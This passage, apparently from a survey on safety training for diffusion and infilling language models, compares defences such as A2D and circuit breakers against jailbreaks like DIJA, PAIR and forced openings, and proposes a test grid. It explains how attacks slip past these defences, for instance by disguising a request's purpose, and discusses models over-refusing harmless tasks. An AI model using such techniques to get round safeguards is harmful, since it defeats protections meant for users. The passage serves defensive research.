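| Dream, refusals | 0.0% | 31.9% | 30.2% | 34.4% | 85.4% |
| Dream, A2D | 0.0% | 3.8% | 9.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

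Ordinary refusal training also used random blanks, yet it did almost nothing against DIJA, which puts harmful text between the blanks. Random masking is therefore not enough if the training examples have no harmful text around the blanks.

Jeung and colleagues also tested infilling by giving the diffusion models a harmful answer with one sentence missing. A2D brought the harmful-response rate close to zero on all three models and to zero on Dream, where every other method left it above 60%. Random masking in training almost never produces such a gap. If each token has a 10% chance of being masked, the chance of masking a given 20-token sentence and nothing else in a 200-token answer is about 6 in 10²⁹. The model must have generalised from scattered masks to a solid gap, which is strong evidence that training needn't include every set S.

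The order of generation mattered little for the DIJA attack, which succeeded at most 3.8% of the time after A2D in any of five orders. It mattered more for PAIR, which succeeded against LLaDA with A2D 8.8% of the time when the model wrote from right to left and 22.5% when it wrote from left to right.

A2D hardly changed the models' ordinary abilities. LLaDA's average score went from 66.6% to 66.2% on general tests, from 41.4% to 40.6% on mathematics and science questions, and from 32.6% to 35.0% on programming. The models still answered all the harmless questions in XSTest. Results were less clear on the 70 longest harmless prompts from OR-Bench, another set of requests that look harmful. LLaDA complied with 55.7% of them before A2D and 47.1% after it, a difference of six prompts, while LLaDA-1.5's compliance rose.

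The paper suggests reading the trained model as a harm classifier combined with a text generator. If c is the model's estimate that the text in place is harmful, and g(v) the probability it would otherwise give token v, then roughly

p(end of text) = c and p(v) = (1 − c) × g(v).

With c at 0.95, a token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03. This interpretation also helps explain why PAIR and ReNeLLM still succeed more often than forced openings. They disguise the purpose of the request, which keeps c low, so the model fills in the blanks as usual. Training at every position doesn't help with harm that the model fails to recognise.

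A2D also has a simple version for left-to-right models, which trains them to write the end-of-text token after a harmful opening. This training cut the success rate of forced openings from 47.5% to 0% against Qwen-2.5-7B and from 46.3% to 0% against Llama-3.1-8B. PAIR's success rate against Llama fell less, from 42.5% to 29.4%. Jeung and colleagues call this test preliminary and give no figures for ability or over-refusal.

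### Changing the internal states

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced an older approach, circuit breakers, in 2024. It changes a model's hidden states, whereas A2D and insertion training change the tokens the model predicts. Training pushes the hidden states on harmful text away from those of a frozen copy of the model, and keeps the hidden states on harmless text close to the copy's. A model that has begun a harmful answer should then be unable to continue it sensibly. The loss applies to hidden states throughout the harmful text, so it isn't concentrated on the opening.

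Young excludes circuit breakers from his theory for a related reason. They act on hidden states, while his result about vanishing gradients concerns output probabilities. But later in 2024, Schwinn and Geisler reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that a modified attack on the numbers representing the input still broke the published circuit-breaker models.

Latent adversarial training also works inside the network. Lyu and colleagues describe it as training the model to behave well even when researchers disturb its hidden states, in some versions to steer it towards harmful behaviour. It can cover disturbances that might not arise from any particular text, while insertion training covers only texts that someone has assembled.

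A method that changes hidden states at every token may also disturb harmless text, because *Any-Depth Alignment* found that harmful content is much harder to detect from hidden states at ordinary tokens than at a reinserted assistant header. Training could focus on the header instead, but that wouldn't help with plain infilling prompts.

### Safety training for infilling

No one seems to have published safety training in infilling format for left-to-right models. The existing work in that format is meant to improve code. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), for example, is about reducing hallucinated code.

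The left-to-right version of A2D would need only a small change. For a harmful program with beginning b, middle m and end e, a developer could train on

−log p(end of text | b, e, m₁ … mⱼ),

with j drawn at random from zero up to the length of the middle. With j at zero the model learns to leave the gap empty, and with larger values it learns to stop partway. Harmless programs would keep their original middles. Despite the drawbacks of an empty gap as a refusal, this would be the easiest version to test first.

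### Harmless tasks that contain harmful text

Many legitimate tasks contain harmful text. A moderator may ask a model to label abusive messages, and a bank may ask it for a course that explains the warning signs in a fraudulent email. In both cases, the model should read the harmful text and complete the task.

A2D's training data could wrongly teach the model to stop whenever there is harmful text nearby. Every blank in a harmful answer has the end-of-text token as its target, even where the missing word is harmless, and the other answers in the data are safe. XSTest and OR-Bench wouldn't reveal this problem, because their requests only look harmful and the models start from an empty answer.

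Training a model to fill blanks in two parts of the same passage might help. In the bank's course, the model should fill a blank in the explanation of the warning signs. But filling in a missing sentence of the fraudulent email could make the fraud more convincing, whatever the course is for. The right response depends on what the missing text would add, not just on the surrounding text or the stated purpose.

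False alarms also add up over a long answer. If a model has a 0.01% chance of breaking off at each token of a harmless answer, independently of the other tokens, it breaks off in about 10% of 1,000-token answers. At 0.1% per token, the figure is 63%. Training that acts at every position therefore needs a much lower error rate per token than training that acts only at the opening. Tests with short answers could easily miss the problem.

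### What to write instead of a refusal

A2D's end token can fill any blank, and the choice of token affected ability more than safety. When Jeung and colleagues used the word "the" as the stop signal instead, DIJA still succeeded only 3.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for the end token. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 55.7% instead of 63.2%. Diffusion models already use the end token to fill unused space, so it probably interferes less with what they have learned.

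Stopping silently may also make a model less safe. *Re-Mask and Redirect* (2026) found that under a stronger attack, a model with A2D gave harmful answers 89.9% of the time, compared with 76.1% for the untreated model. The paper attributes this to the lack of any refusal text in the answer. A2D's near-zero rates in its own tests therefore don't extend to every way of interfering with generation.

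Another option is to steer the model towards a harmless continuation without refusing. *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) does this during denoising, building on the method of Yusuf and colleagues. On LLaDA's base model, it lowered the share of unsafe continuations from 38.6% to 29.4%, against 32.4% for the earlier method. A third method reached 22.4%, but its text was much less fluent, with a perplexity of 225 against 42.1. (Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to another language model.) A steered continuation fits the surrounding text better than a refusal does, but so far steering leaves much more harmful output than A2D left in its own tests.

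Young notes that refusing in the middle of an answer can be worse than finishing it and adding context. For example, instructions for handling a dangerous chemical might list the precautions after the steps, and a model that stopped halfway would leave them out.

### Covering enough cases

No method can train on all 3.4 × 10³⁸ sets of positions, so each has to select some. A2D selects them at random, which takes little compute. If it used 1,733 harmful answers for ten rounds, as the appendix implies, it trained on only about 17,000 partly blank texts. Insertion training searches for hard cases, but for each example it must score one harmful continuation and four refusal openings at each of 32 positions, or 160 pieces of text.

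*Self-ReSET* (Zhang et al.) trains the model on its own mistakes, which keeps the number of cases manageable and suits everyday use. This approach suits infilling less well, because someone else supplies the text on both sides of the gap, and the model might never have written anything like it.

A developer could combine these approaches by using random blanks for broad coverage, adding the model's own mistakes, and reserving the search for the sets where the model still fails in testing. That requires tests that cover more than harmful openings.

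### A test grid

A suitable test would start from 400-token harmful answers and vary three things separately. Here, a span is a run of consecutive harmful tokens.

| What varies | Values | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the harmful span | 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | Whether protection depends on position |
| Length of the span | 10, 40 or 80 tokens | Whether more harmful text makes the model less likely to stop |
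| Share of the text in place | 25%, 50% or 90% | Whether the model still stops when little is left to fill |

This gives 36 combinations. Apart from the harmful span, the text already in place should be neutral. Otherwise, increasing its share of the response would also increase the amount of harmful text. A diffusion model could handle all 36 combinations. An ordinary chat model could handle the 20 in which the text in place can form an unbroken opening that includes the whole span. Infilling models could handle those that leave a single gap.

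Testing 100 requests for each combination would require 3,600 completions per model. A measured rate of 10% would then have a standard error of three percentage points, which is small enough to detect large differences between positions. Judges should read the whole text but score only the harm that the model added. They should also record whether the model stopped, refused or wrote something harmless, because a search for refusal phrases would find only the refusals.

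Researchers should run the same test on the base model, because the aligned model's rate of harmful answers is not enough to measure how much protection comes from safety training. In *Beyond Token Positions*, when a compliant phrase was forced at the start of the response, LLaDA's base model gave harmful answers 94.6% of the time, hardly more often than the aligned model. When the phrase was three quarters of the way in, the rates were 88.8% for the base model and 29.7% for the aligned model, so much of the protection from safety training remained.

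Each combination also needs two harmless controls. One would replace the harmful span with neutral text of the same length, to check that the model can still fill in the blanks. The other would keep the harmful span but use it in a legitimate task, such as labelling or explaining it. A model that stops in the second control has learned to react to harmful words, regardless of what it would write in the blanks.

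Developers could train on some combinations and test on the others. For instance, they might train only on spans in the first half of the text, with at most half of the text in place. If the model also stopped for spans in the second half and for small gaps, it would have learned something more general than a list of positions. If it failed there, the pattern of failures would show which cases to add to the training data.
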